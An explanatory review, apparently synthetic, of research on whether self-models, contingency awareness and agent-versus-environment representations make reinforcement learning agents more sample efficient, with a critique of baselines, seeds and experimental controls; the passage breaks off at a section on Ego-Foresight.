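# Do self-models and attention schemas help artificial agents learn faster?

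## What is a self-model, and how is learning efficiency measured?

A self-model is a representation inside an agent that describes or predicts something about the agent, such as where its limbs are, what it is attending to, or how likely it is to succeed. The human brain has a model of the body, which is why a person can touch their nose with their eyes shut. Engineers have given self-models to robots for about two decades, and more recently to neural networks that classify images or play games. Some of these projects report that the self-model let the agent learn from less experience. Others found no gain, and in many that did, the comparison does not establish whether the self-model caused it.

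### Agents and how they learn

An agent is anything that observes an environment and acts on it. For example, a robot arm learning to catch a ball observes through cameras and joint sensors and acts by sending commands to its motors. At the end of each throw, it receives a reward of 1 for a catch or 0 for a miss. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust an agent's behavior so that it collects more reward over time.

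Model-free reinforcement learning learns directly from the reward, strengthening whatever commands tended to precede a catch. Model-based reinforcement learning first learns a world model, which predicts what will happen, then uses the predictions to choose or practice actions. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and the next state. They use "planning" for any extra computation that improves an agent's decisions without new data.

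An auxiliary task is an extra training objective added to the main one. The arm's network might have to predict where the ball will be a tenth of a second from now, although only catches earn reward. This can help even if the agent never uses the prediction, because learning to make it can improve the features that the rest of the network relies on. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with MR.Q, a model-free agent that learned to predict its next internal state, the reward and the end of the episode, but never planned with those predictions. Across ten groups of control tasks and games, it matched or beat Newt, an agent that does plan with a world model. A self-model could likewise help because the agent uses it, or only because learning it improves the features used by the rest of the network.

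Training starts from random network weights and involves many random choices, so two runs of the same method rarely produce the same result. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting point. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single agent to one rat in a maze, and the algorithm that produced it to the rat's subspecies. We can learn little about an algorithm from one agent, just as we can learn little about a subspecies from one rat's trip through the maze.

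### Kinds of self-model

*On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines self-modeling as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics, which for its robots means how the body moves. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that also includes models of one's decision-making and attention, and it trains networks to predict their own internal activity. Five kinds of self-model, grouped by what they represent, recur in the experiments.

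| What the self-model represents | What it would hold in the catching arm |
|---|---|
| Body | How far the elbow turns for a given motor command |
| Location in the scene | Which moving shape in the camera image is the arm, and how far it is from the ball |
| Attention | Whether the network is currently weighting the ball or the thrower's hand, and where that weighting will go next |
| Internal activations | The values that units in a hidden layer of the network are taking |
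| Competence | The chance of catching this throw, and the sorts of throw the arm usually misses |

Attention here means selecting some information for stronger processing. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, attention consists of learned weights that set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. An attention schema is an agent's model of its own attention. The term comes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory of how the brain controls attention. Many networks have attention but no attention schema, because they select information without representing that selection.

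The line between self and world is less clear in practice than in the table. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave their self-models the robot's joint positions and speeds, its velocity and its tilt, but not the position of the target. But how a leg moves when a motor turns depends on the floor as well as the leg, so the model also learned something about the floor. Similarly, a world model that predicts the whole camera image of a catch has to predict the arm along with the ball, so it includes a self-model that is hard to separate from the rest.

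Self-models can also be sorted by how much of the agent's history they include. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) describes four levels. A system at the lowest level tracks only its task. A system at the second level has private calibration signals that steady its movements, one at the third has identifiers that link one episode to another, and one at the fourth has a narrative of its own states, abilities and past. The term "self-model" can therefore cover both a correction for a sagging elbow and a narrative of the agent's past, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

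Some self-models are explicit, meaning that they are a separate component or output that a researcher can read and remove. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an explicit self-model for agents built on language models. It is a record with eleven fields, including estimates of competence, limits of knowledge and current uncertainty. The agent consults the record before acting and updates it afterwards, using only evidence whose origin it can trace.

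An implicit self-model holds the same kind of information spread through the network's weights. Researchers look for one by training a small separate program to estimate, for example, the elbow's angle from the network's activations. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a self-model's contents should guide self-prediction and planning, and an experimenter should check this by editing them. For the catching arm, an experimenter could edit the self-model to represent the forearm as ten centimeters longer than it is. If the hand then stops short of the ball, the self-model was guiding the movement.

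Self-models also differ in origin. A self-model is supplied if the designers give it to the agent, for instance by entering the arm's dimensions. It is trained if the training objective requires it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had simulated robots move at random and trained a network to predict the resulting states, while Premakumar and colleagues added outputs that had to match the network's own hidden activations. A self-model is emergent if the agent learns it without such an objective, as when an arm rewarded only for catches develops a readable estimate of its elbow angle. Origin affects what an experiment can prove. Researchers can train the same agent with and without a supplied or trained self-model. When the self-model is emergent, they have no ready-made version of the agent that lacks it, so the best available test is usually to damage the self-model and see what fails.

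### Measures of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little experience or data an agent needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to do so. Final performance is the level it reaches after long training, and generalization is how well it does on cases or tasks that differ from those in training. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest.

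Suppose two versions of the arm learn to catch, with invented numbers throughout. Agent A has a self-model, which it uses to practice by replaying recorded ball flights against a simulated arm. This practice takes 350 network updates after each real throw. Agent B has no self-model and makes 10 updates per throw. A real throw takes 10 seconds, a simulated throw takes a hundredth of a second, and the computer makes 10 updates per second between throws.

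| Measure | Agent A, with a self-model | Agent B, without | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws needed to catch 80% | 2,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Network updates needed to catch 80% | 700,000 | 100,000 | B |
| Time to 80% on a real arm | 25 hours | 31 hours | A |
| Time to 80% in a fast simulator | 19 hours | 3 hours | B |
| Catches after 50,000 throws | 88% | 95% | B |
| Catches with an unfamiliar ball, on first reaching 80% | 65% | 45% | A |

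A researcher could truthfully report that the self-model let the agent learn from one-fifth as many throws or that it made learning take seven times as much computation. Which figure matters depends on the setting. Real throws take time and wear out motors, so roboticists mostly care about sample efficiency. In a fast simulator, throws take almost no time, so agent B, which has no self-model, is the obvious choice.

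Atari 100k, a widely used test of sample efficiency, gives an agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 video games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 1.85 hours of play per game. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) compared two agents on that budget. SimPLe, which trains inside a learned model of each game, needed more than three weeks of training, while a modified version of the model-free agent Rainbow needed less than a day. Each agent scored higher than the other on 13 of the 26 games.

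However, learning from less data does not always require more computation. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that practices in a compressed internal world rather than in predicted images. The agent used less total computation than two model-free methods on the same training schedule.

How fast an agent appears to learn also depends on whether learning is measured in episodes or steps. Patterson and colleagues imagine a model-based agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode, while a model-free agent happens to reach the goal in 100. On a graph with episodes on the horizontal axis, the model-based agent seems to have learned the maze by its second episode. On a graph with steps on that axis, most of the difference may disappear.

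The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games similarly measures only one kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists data, time, computation and risk as resources an agent might save, but counts only the moves it makes on first contact with a game. Reasoning between moves doesn't affect the score, which falls with the square of the number of moves. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, an agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline keeps a quarter of the credit. By this measure, the best AI is already ahead of people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Under the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost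 less because Astra finished games in fewer moves and so made fewer calls to the model.

### Why a self-model might save data

The usual argument for self-models, given by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, is that a robot can try out behaviors internally instead of on the machine, and can reuse the model for its next task because the model describes the body rather than any one task. However, van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a learned model contains no more evidence than the data it was trained on. An agent can also store its experiences and train on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. Imagined experience that starts from situations the agent has already seen should teach it no more than replaying the stored originals. They expect a learned model to help where replay can't, chiefly in looking ahead from a situation the agent has never encountered. In a small maze experiment,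 searching further ahead with a learned model did reduce the number of steps the agent needed. A self-model of the arm should therefore be most useful for throws unlike any in memory, since replay can provide extra practice on old throws with less computation.

### Conditions of a fair test

Both agents need the same information. If an arm with a self-model reads its joint sensors, the arm without one must read them too, or the experiment measures the value of the sensors instead of the self-model. Differences in information can be easy to miss. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same number of recorded states, but the agents with self-models also had the true reward formula, so they could score any number of simulated attempts. For walking, this advantage was probably small because the formula was just forward speed, which the self-model already predicted.

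Better memory can also raise an agent's score, so researchers who add it and a self-model at the same time could easily credit the wrong one. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it had saved, and 98.6% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar increase for an earlier model.

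The agents being compared should also match in parameters and computation, because a self-model adds weights to the network and often adds training. Kielak attributed SimPLe's apparent advantage to more training on each piece of data. Standard Rainbow makes one update for every four interactions, while SimPLe generates 800,000 imagined steps for every 6,400 real ones. When Kielak gave Rainbow eight updates per interaction, it matched SimPLe's performance.

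The agent used for comparison also needs proper tuning. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which introduced SimPLe, tuned only two of Rainbow's settings, on a single game, Pong. The tuned Rainbow waited 20,000 interactions before its first update, a fifth of the 100,000 it was allowed. Van Hasselt and colleagues cut that wait to 1,600, updated the agent after every interaction, and increased the number of steps over which it adds up rewards from 3 to 20, a value the original tuning hadn't tried. Their version of Rainbow matched SimPLe's score after 70,000 interactions and finished about 25% higher.

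It is harder to say how many seeds are enough. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts a demonstration in which researchers ran one algorithm ten times, split the runs into two groups of five, and got learning curves that seemed to come from two different algorithms. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, estimates that reliably identifying the best algorithm takes hundreds to thousands of seeds per environment, which is more than almost anyone can run. Experiments with three to ten seeds can still establish a large effect, but a gap of a few points between two averages is little evidence that one algorithm is better.

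The last condition, and the one most relevant to self-models, is a control in which the extra component models something other than the agent. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that predicting the environment helps an agent even if it never plans with the predictions. An arm that learns faster while predicting its own elbow may therefore be benefiting from prediction in general. The control agent should have an equally large component that predicts something else, such as the thrower's elbow. That target should be about as hard to learn and as relevant to catching, because beating an agent that has to predict noise wouldn't show that self-modeling in particular helps. Neither Kwiatkowski and colleagues nor Premakumar and colleagues ran such a control, since their baselines had no extra model.

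Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a world model rather than a self-model in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, but their controls help separate the sources of an improvement. They trained a language agent on simulated household chores. With roughly equal experience, standard training reached 63.5% success, and the simpler version of their method, in which a world model helps rate the actions the agent considered, reached 88.4%. A control that dropped the ratings but still restarted attempts from intermediate points to collect experience reached 78.5%. About 15 of the 25 points were therefore gained without the ratings, though that share is rough because there were only three runs each, with a spread of more than 9 points between runs. On harder science tasks, the same control gained only 1.5 of 7.9 points, so most of the improvement there seems to depend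 on the ratings.

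## Does a robot learn faster with a model of its own body?

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors, but no plan of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate self-models that might explain the reading. It then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, made that movement, and used the result to revise the candidates. After 16 rounds it used the most accurate candidate to design a way of walking. When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot used the same process to detect the shorter leg and design a new gait.

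The robot needed only 16 movements, while other robots had needed hundreds or thousands of physical tests to recover by trial and error. But the experiment included no robot without a self-model. The two comparison methods also built self-models, using the same number of movements and similar computation, and differed only in choosing movements at random. They identified the robot's shape less often, which is evidence that choosing informative movements helps, not that having a self-model does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also point out that the designers helped the robot by giving it a physics simulator in which to build its candidate self-models.

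In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson, at Columbia University, did without the simulator. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the university's account of the work, describes a four-jointed arm that moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, its self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimeters. Using only the self-model, the arm picked up an object and put it in a container in 44% of attempts. When it could correct its position between steps, it succeeded every time. The researchers then replaced one part with a deformed one, and the arm detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed work with little loss of performance. These results show that the self-model was good enough to plan with, but not how much data an arm without one would have needed.

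### Learning a body from camera images

More recent self-models learn from images. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; journal version 2025) used one ordinary camera where earlier work had needed five depth cameras. Given the joint angles of a four-jointed arm and a point in space, the model estimates whether the arm occupies that point. It learns by turning its estimates into a silhouette and comparing that with the camera's view. The team collected 12,000 images and kept 2,000 for testing. One arm then used its self-model to trace a spiral and reach around obstacles, without any equations describing its joints.

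To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues fitted a bent link and retrained the model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. Its predictions came to match the bent arm again, but Hu and colleagues measured this by comparing images. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. Their images were almost equally accurate, 0.55 decibels apart on a standard scale, but one model misjudged the position of the hand by 34 millimeters on average and the other by 2.5. A retrained self-model could therefore predict accurate images of a bent arm and still send its hand to the wrong place.

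Chen and Tan's method needed much less data. For a real six-jointed arm, they used 202 images of different poses, along with pictures of the arm at rest and some measured positions of a marker on its hand. Part of the reduction came from specifying in advance which joints connect to which, something Hu and colleagues' arm had to learn. The self-model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimeters, against 11.7 for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model. But the standard model did slightly better when the arm reached for the 12 targets that both could handle, missing by 4.8 millimeters against 6.0. Chen and Tan did not test how their method handles damage to the arm.

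Visual self-models also depend on good viewing conditions. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, repeated Hu and colleagues' experiment and found that blur and other image noise raised the error three- to fivefold, although filtering the images removed most of the increase. Against a background of colorful leaves, the original method could hardly find the arm. The review *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that the method assumes the robot already knows which body in the picture is its own.

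A self-model may not be the fastest way for a robot to recover from damage. A robot can instead adjust its behavior directly, without first working out what has happened to its body. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes self-modeling as needing more samples but able to cope with very large changes. Direct adjustment often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation in which it learned. On this account, a self-model lets a robot recover from a wider range of injuries.

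### Practice inside a self-model

In 2022, Kwiatkowski and colleagues set out to measure how much data a self-model saves. Each simulated robot first fitted its self-model to a record of its own random movements.

The robot then learns a task inside the self-model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behavior. The simulator provides a starting state, and a small network called the policy chooses an action. The self-model predicts the next state, the policy chooses another action based on that prediction, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. The researchers' reward formula scores each step. The policy receives no more real states until training is over and it takes control of the robot. For comparison, the researchers trained PPO directly on the same number of real states.

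This kind of practice follows Dyna, a design the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a model from its experience, then uses the model to generate extra experience for a model-free learner. Dyna agents normally learn from both real and imagined experience, but these robots practiced only on imagined experience.

The team tested six bodies from the PyBullet simulator, including a four-legged "Ant" and a humanoid. They measured each body's complexity by its degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of joint movements it can make independently. The more degrees of freedom a body had, the larger the percentage gain from the self-model. With 1,000 recorded states, the R² was 0.90, meaning that a straight line accounts for 90% of the variation in the gain between bodies. (The caption of the graph gives 10 samples instead of 1,000.)

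They then repeated the comparison on a real four-legged robot with 12 motors. The robot collected 6,000 states in attempts of 100 steps each, using its own sensors and a motion-capture system. The policy trained in the self-model did 3,000% better than the one trained directly on the data.

With a self-model trained on more data, the Ant could learn a complete gait. After 100,000 imagined steps it had learned to catch itself as it fell, and by 500,000 it landed on all four legs and took its first steps. As it neared a million, it walked continuously. Learning in the original simulator took about as long, so the Ant needed less real experience with the self-model but just as much practice. The researchers then changed the reward to upward speed and trained a new policy in the same self-model, and the Ant learned to jump without any new data.

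### How large was the gain?

The 3,000% figure is a poor measure of how well the robot walked, because the robot without a self-model never walked forward. If that robot had drifted 2 centimeters while the one with a self-model covered 62, the gain would have been 3,000%. With a drift of only 1 centimeter, the gain would have been 6,100%, even though the robot with the self-model walked no better. The team also tried the self-model with a simpler controller that moves the legs in a fixed rhythm. With this controller, the robot without a self-model did walk, though it turned more and made less progress than the robot with one, and the difference between them was less pronounced.

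The same problem affects the link with complexity. A body with more joints is harder to control, so PPO probably achieves less with it from 1,000 states. The percentage gain would then rise with the number of joints even if the self-model worked equally well for every body. There were also only six bodies, so the usual 95% confidence interval around an R² of 0.90 runs from about 0.35 to 0.99. More complex bodies probably did show larger gains in this experiment, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain, and the bodies also differed in shape, weight and balance.

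PPO was also a weak baseline because it needs new experience after every update, which makes it stable but wasteful of data. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2025), PPO needed 27.5 million simulator steps to train a 12-jointed robot to a good standard, so it has barely begun to learn after 1,000 states, or even 6,000.

Affonso and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which agents with and without a model all used PPO and had plenty of data. Their model predicts the robot's joint positions, speeds and tilt, much like Kwiatkowski's, but it also predicts the reward. In ordinary training, each simulated robot takes 16 simulator steps between updates. In their version, the learned model gradually takes over the last four. On the Unitree Go1, the robot for which they had tuned the method, this cut the simulator steps needed to reach the same standard by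 29%, to 19.6 million, and cut training time by 12%. These savings are useful but much smaller than the 3,000% figure.

They applied the same settings to three other robots. All four have 12 joints.

| Robot | Reward with 12 simulator steps | With 16 simulator steps | With 12 simulator steps and 4 imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| Unitree Go2 | 25.1 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
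| ANYmal-C | 10.8 | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| ANYmal-D | 6.9 | 12.6 | 11.6 |

Compared with 12 simulator steps alone, adding the imagined steps raised the reward by 157% on the Go1 but by 39% on the Go2, which has a similar body. The number of joints can't explain that difference, but some of it may come from the reward formulas, which vary between robots. On the two ANYmals, imagined steps were slightly worse than simulated ones, though the gaps were small compared with the variation between the three seeds. The Go1's reward fell to 9.2 when the model supplied four steps from the start of training, before its predictions were accurate.

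### Is it the self-model or just a model?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared model-based agents that had self-models with model-free agents that didn't, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of modeling oneself from the benefit of having any model to practice in. Dyna, a model-based method, reduces the data needed even for an agent with no body to model. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues, reports that Dyna learned the best route through a maze in 62,000 steps, while a standard model-free method took 531,000. Dyna used about six times as much computation.

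Models of a whole scene can have the same effect. *WorldSample* (2026) describes real robots that practice in a learned model that generates video of the arm, the objects and their surroundings. They reached 95% success at an insertion task with half as many real steps as the comparison methods, and at a sorting task with a third fewer. The model includes the robot, but the result provides no evidence that modeling the robot is what reduced the number of real steps.

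Practicing in a body model can also make learning worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report even larger gains with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a more advanced relative of Dyna. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with soft actor-critic, the same learner without the imagined data. This comparison is fairer than one with PPO because soft actor-critic uses experience replay. The agents worked from body measurements such as joint positions, so they mostly modeled their own movement. MBPO learned faster on six OpenAI Gym tasks. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it never did better than random behavior, while soft actor-critic improved steadily.

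The two collections use the same physics engine and have similar tasks, so it is hard to predict from the body alone whether a model will help. The failures included making a humanoid and a one-legged hopper stand. The hopper's body is much simpler than the humanoid's, but its model was less accurate, with errors larger than the quantities it was predicting. These results don't fit a simple rule that more joints mean more benefit. They suggest that the model's accuracy matters at least as much as the number of joints, and that a simple body isn't always easy to predict.

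### Separating the self from the task

Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain their results by saying that ordinary reinforcement learning mixes knowledge of how the body moves with knowledge of what the task requires, while a self-model keeps knowledge of the body separate so it can be reused. They suggest that a simple animal with few tasks can manage with a single combined model, but an animal with many joints and many tasks can't. They think the advantage of a separate self-model may have contributed to the origin of self-awareness.

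The jumping experiment supports the claim about reuse, because the Ant learned a second task from data it had collected before either task was set. But the self-model may not have been essential. The recorded states already included upward speed, so a model-free agent that learns from stored experience could have scored the old records with the new task's formula and trained on them. The researchers didn't test such an agent. Going from six simulated bodies to the evolution of self-awareness is a much bigger leap, and for now it is speculation.

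A model also only has to leave out the task to be reusable, so it can include as much of the robot's surroundings as the designers like. In *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning*, Sebastián and Pfisterer (2026) argue for separating only the goals and priorities from the rest of a robot's knowledge. They group the robot's body and sensors with the layout of its environment because all of these exist whatever the robot is trying to do. If they are right, Kwiatkowski's robots benefited from separating the task from everything else, and modeling the self in particular added nothing further.

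The two explanations are hard to tell apart with a robot walking on an empty floor, where there is little to model except the body. Suppose instead that a legged robot has to push a ball. One agent learns a single model of everything, while another learns a model of its body and a separate model of the ball and floor. Both have the same total model size, data, reward formula and learning algorithm. They practice inside their models until they can do the task, and then the experimenters make the floor slippery. The second agent can keep its body model and relearn the rest. If it recovers with less new data than the first, the advantage comes from the separate self-model. Comparing both agents with a third that has no model and learns from stored experience would show how much either model helps. To test the link with complexity, the experimenters could lock some of one robot's joints, which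 reduces its degrees of freedom without changing its weight or task.

The nearest existing experiment gives a video-predicting network a model of the robot's body. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same network, trained on the same recordings. One received the robot's planned positions as numbers, and the other received them as pictures of the robot drawn from its design files. The pictures supplied the shape of the body, which the first version had to learn. On recordings of a real arm, the version with pictures matched the true video more closely, scoring 21.9 decibels against 18.6. It also predicted the parts of the image outside the robot more accurately. It had some extra information about depth, but a separate test suggests that this added only about 0.2 decibels.

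Even this comparison doesn't isolate knowledge of the body, because pictures may suit a video network better than numbers do. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the network predicted video, but did not train a robot inside the network to see whether the robot learned from less data.

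## Does it help an agent to tell itself apart from its surroundings?

Unlike a robot that reads its own joint sensors, an agent that sees only a picture has to work out which body is its own, as a person does when starting an unfamiliar video game with several figures on the screen. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, calls this process self-orienting. Under the paper's definition, an agent represents itself when it represents a body at a particular time and place and recognizes that body as its own.

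In one study, 124 people played simple video games in which they had to pick themselves out of a set of candidates to play well. People were nearly optimal at finding themselves. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex games.

Suppose there are four identical figures, and the three that the player doesn't control move up, down, left or right at random. An optimal player can press "up" and rule out every figure that went another way. Each decoy has a one in four chance of surviving a press, so the chance that all three are gone is 42% after one press, 82% after two and 95% after three. A player that remembers which figures are left needs only a few moves to find its own figure. A reinforcement learning algorithm that starts from random weights has to discover from reward alone that its first few moves can serve as a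 test.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that self-orienting lets people adapt flexibly to new settings. However, the games tested how well players locate themselves, not whether this helps them learn anything else. The human players had also spent their lives controlling a body, and most had probably controlled video game characters too, so some of the gap may come from prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge can make a large difference. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with several kinds of AI on 12 grid-based games. Objects were labeled only by color, so players had to act to find out which one they controlled, what the others did and how to win. Deep reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more steps than people to win a level for the first time. Language models trained to reason step by step needed roughly as many steps as people, though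 their weights didn't change during play. The best of them, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people and 28% for the model-free reinforcement learning agent.

The language models already had knowledge from their earlier training, and their instructions included general hints about grid games. These scores measure learning a whole game, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from self-orienting.

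### Finding what responds to the controls

Researchers had tried to build self-orienting into game-playing agents long before this. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) uses an idea from research on infants. Contingency awareness means recognizing that one's own actions control some of what one will see next and that the environment controls the rest.

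They defined the contingent region as the set of pixels whose next color depends on what the agent does now. After a history of play h, the region is

C(h) = {(x, y) : oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵇ(x, y) for some actions a and b},

where oᵃ(x, y) is the color that the pixel at (x, y) will have if the agent takes action a. In *Freeway*, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the region surrounds the chicken and leaves out the cars. In shooting games it can also include the player's missiles. The contingent region is therefore whatever the agent's actions affect immediately, which can be more than its body.

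An Atari emulator can save and reload a game, so Bellemare and colleagues could try every action from the same moment and see which pixels differed. They used the results to train a predictor of which pixels depend on the action. In every game that had a player's figure, the predictor found the area around it, although on average only 40% of the pixels it marked actually depended on the action. They attribute the low figure to working in blocks of five by five pixels.

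They then tracked the figure's position on a 10-by-10 grid and gave the agent a separate copy of each visual feature for each position. The agent could then learn that a red object at the top of the screen is dangerous when the figure is nearby and harmless otherwise. They tested the method on 46 games they hadn't used to design it and concluded that contingency awareness is generally useful for model-free agents. The method also multiplies the number of features by 100, so agents with and without it differ in more than whether they know their own position.

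Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found the player's figure without reloading the game. Their network predicted from two consecutive frames which action the agent had taken between them. It divided the screen into a grid and gave each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. To predict the action, the network had to put most of the weight on cells that revealed it, and these usually contained the player's figure. Choi and colleagues took the cell with the largest weight as the agent's location.

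To encourage exploration, they gave the agent a bonus proportional to 1/√n on its nth visit to a location, so new places were worth more than familiar ones. They added this bonus to A2C, a standard model-free agent, and tested it on eight games, most of which give rewards so rarely that A2C makes little progress. The table shows the best average scores on five of these games during 100 million steps of training.

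| Game | No bonus | Bonus for new screens | Bonus for new locations | Bonus for new locations, using the console's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| *Freeway* | 7 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,099 | 829 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| *Private Eye* | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

The agent with a bonus for new screens is a useful control because it had the same kind of bonus but counted whole images instead of the player's locations. It scored lower than the location-based agent on all eight games, so the gain didn't come just from having a bonus. The last column suggests that more accurate information about the agent would have helped further in *Private Eye* and *Venture*. But knowing one's location wasn't the only way to explore well, since two other methods scored over 1,000 on *Venture* with less than half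 as many steps.

There is a good reason for this kind of bonus to track the agent rather than some other object. It rewards the agent when the tracked object reaches a new place, which is only useful if the agent can move that object. In *Freeway*, a bonus for new car positions would reward the agent even for standing still, because the cars move on their own.

### Labeling the robot's pixels

Robotics researchers have mostly treated distinguishing the agent from its surroundings as an auxiliary task. *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues, 2023) introduces SEAR, a method that trains agents to identify which pixels in a camera image belong to the robot. SEAR is built on DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that learns to control robots from images.

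DrQ-v2 has an encoder, which turns each image X into a list of numbers, and a critic, which uses the list to estimate future reward. SEAR splits the list in two. From the first part, a decoder predicts a mask M, in which each pixel of the robot is 1 and every other pixel is 0. From the second part, another decoder reconstructs the whole image. The agent learns by minimizing

L = L_critic + c₁‖X − X̂‖² + c₂ BCE(M, M̂).

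L_critic is the critic's error, and X̂ and M̂ are the predicted image and mask. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the decoder gives a lower probability to each pixel's correct label. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the two auxiliary tasks. The agent needs masks only during training, and afterwards acts from the image alone.

Gmelin and colleagues argue that telling itself apart from its surroundings helps an agent because most manipulation tasks begin with moving the arm to an object. Until the arm makes contact, the expected reward depends mostly on the arm's own position. An agent with separate features for the arm should learn to reach the object early and then learn how the arm affects objects.

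SEAR was tested on 18 simulated tasks with five robots, including arms that opened doors and moved kettles, a hand that used a hammer, and a walker. It matched or beat all the baselines on every task. The paper shows the gain in learning curves but gives no overall figure for how much data SEAR saved. In a harder test, where one agent learned 50 tasks together, SEAR did no better than the baselines.

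The baselines make this comparison more informative than most. One reconstructed the image without a mask, to test whether reconstruction alone would help as much. It performed well, but SEAR equaled or beat it. In another test, on two tasks, Gmelin and colleagues gave DrQ-v2 the mask as an extra input. This agent had the same information about the robot as SEAR, and more direct access to it, but learned less well. The benefit therefore seems to come from the features the encoder learns by having to predict the mask.

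SEAR performed only slightly worse when Gmelin and colleagues added a lot of noise to the masks or replaced them with rough patches around the joints. This tolerance for error matters because the masks came from the simulator, and a real robot would need a separate network to produce them. The team trained such a network on about 100 hand-labeled images, and it gave good masks even from new viewpoints, but they did not train SEAR on a real robot. The method offers no benefit if the robot is out of view, as it may be when the camera is mounted on the robot itself.

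Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba (2024), in *DEAR*, removed the image reconstruction. Their objection was that SEAR's second set of features describes the whole image, robot included, so it doesn't cleanly separate the robot from the rest. DEAR splits the encoder's output into agent features z_A and environment features z_E. It predicts the mask from z_A and penalizes any overlap between the two:

L = L_RL + α BCE(M, M̂) + β |cos(z_A, z_E)|.

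L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The last term is zero when the two lists of numbers are at right angles and grows as they become more alike.

Pore and colleagues compared DEAR with DrQ-v2, SEAR and a method called TED on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. On three control tasks with distracting backgrounds, they report that DEAR improved sample efficiency by at least 25% relative to SEAR. On two kitchen tasks, the improvement over the baselines was about 10%. But training on each episode took about 28% longer than with DrQ-v2, so using 10% less data would not make training faster in a simulator.

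On one of the distracting tasks, the mask loss alone improved on DrQ-v2, the separation loss alone did not, and using both auxiliary losses worked best. Keeping two sets of features apart evidently helps little unless something determines what each set should describe. Here the mask did that by tying one set to the robot.

### Finding the robot from its own motion

A mask of the robot's body leaves out any tool the robot is holding. In *Ego-Foresight*, Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) replaced the mask with a prediction task. They reasoned that a robot's movements are easier to predict from its commands than anything else in view, so an agent that tries to predict the effects of its commands should learn to represent its body.

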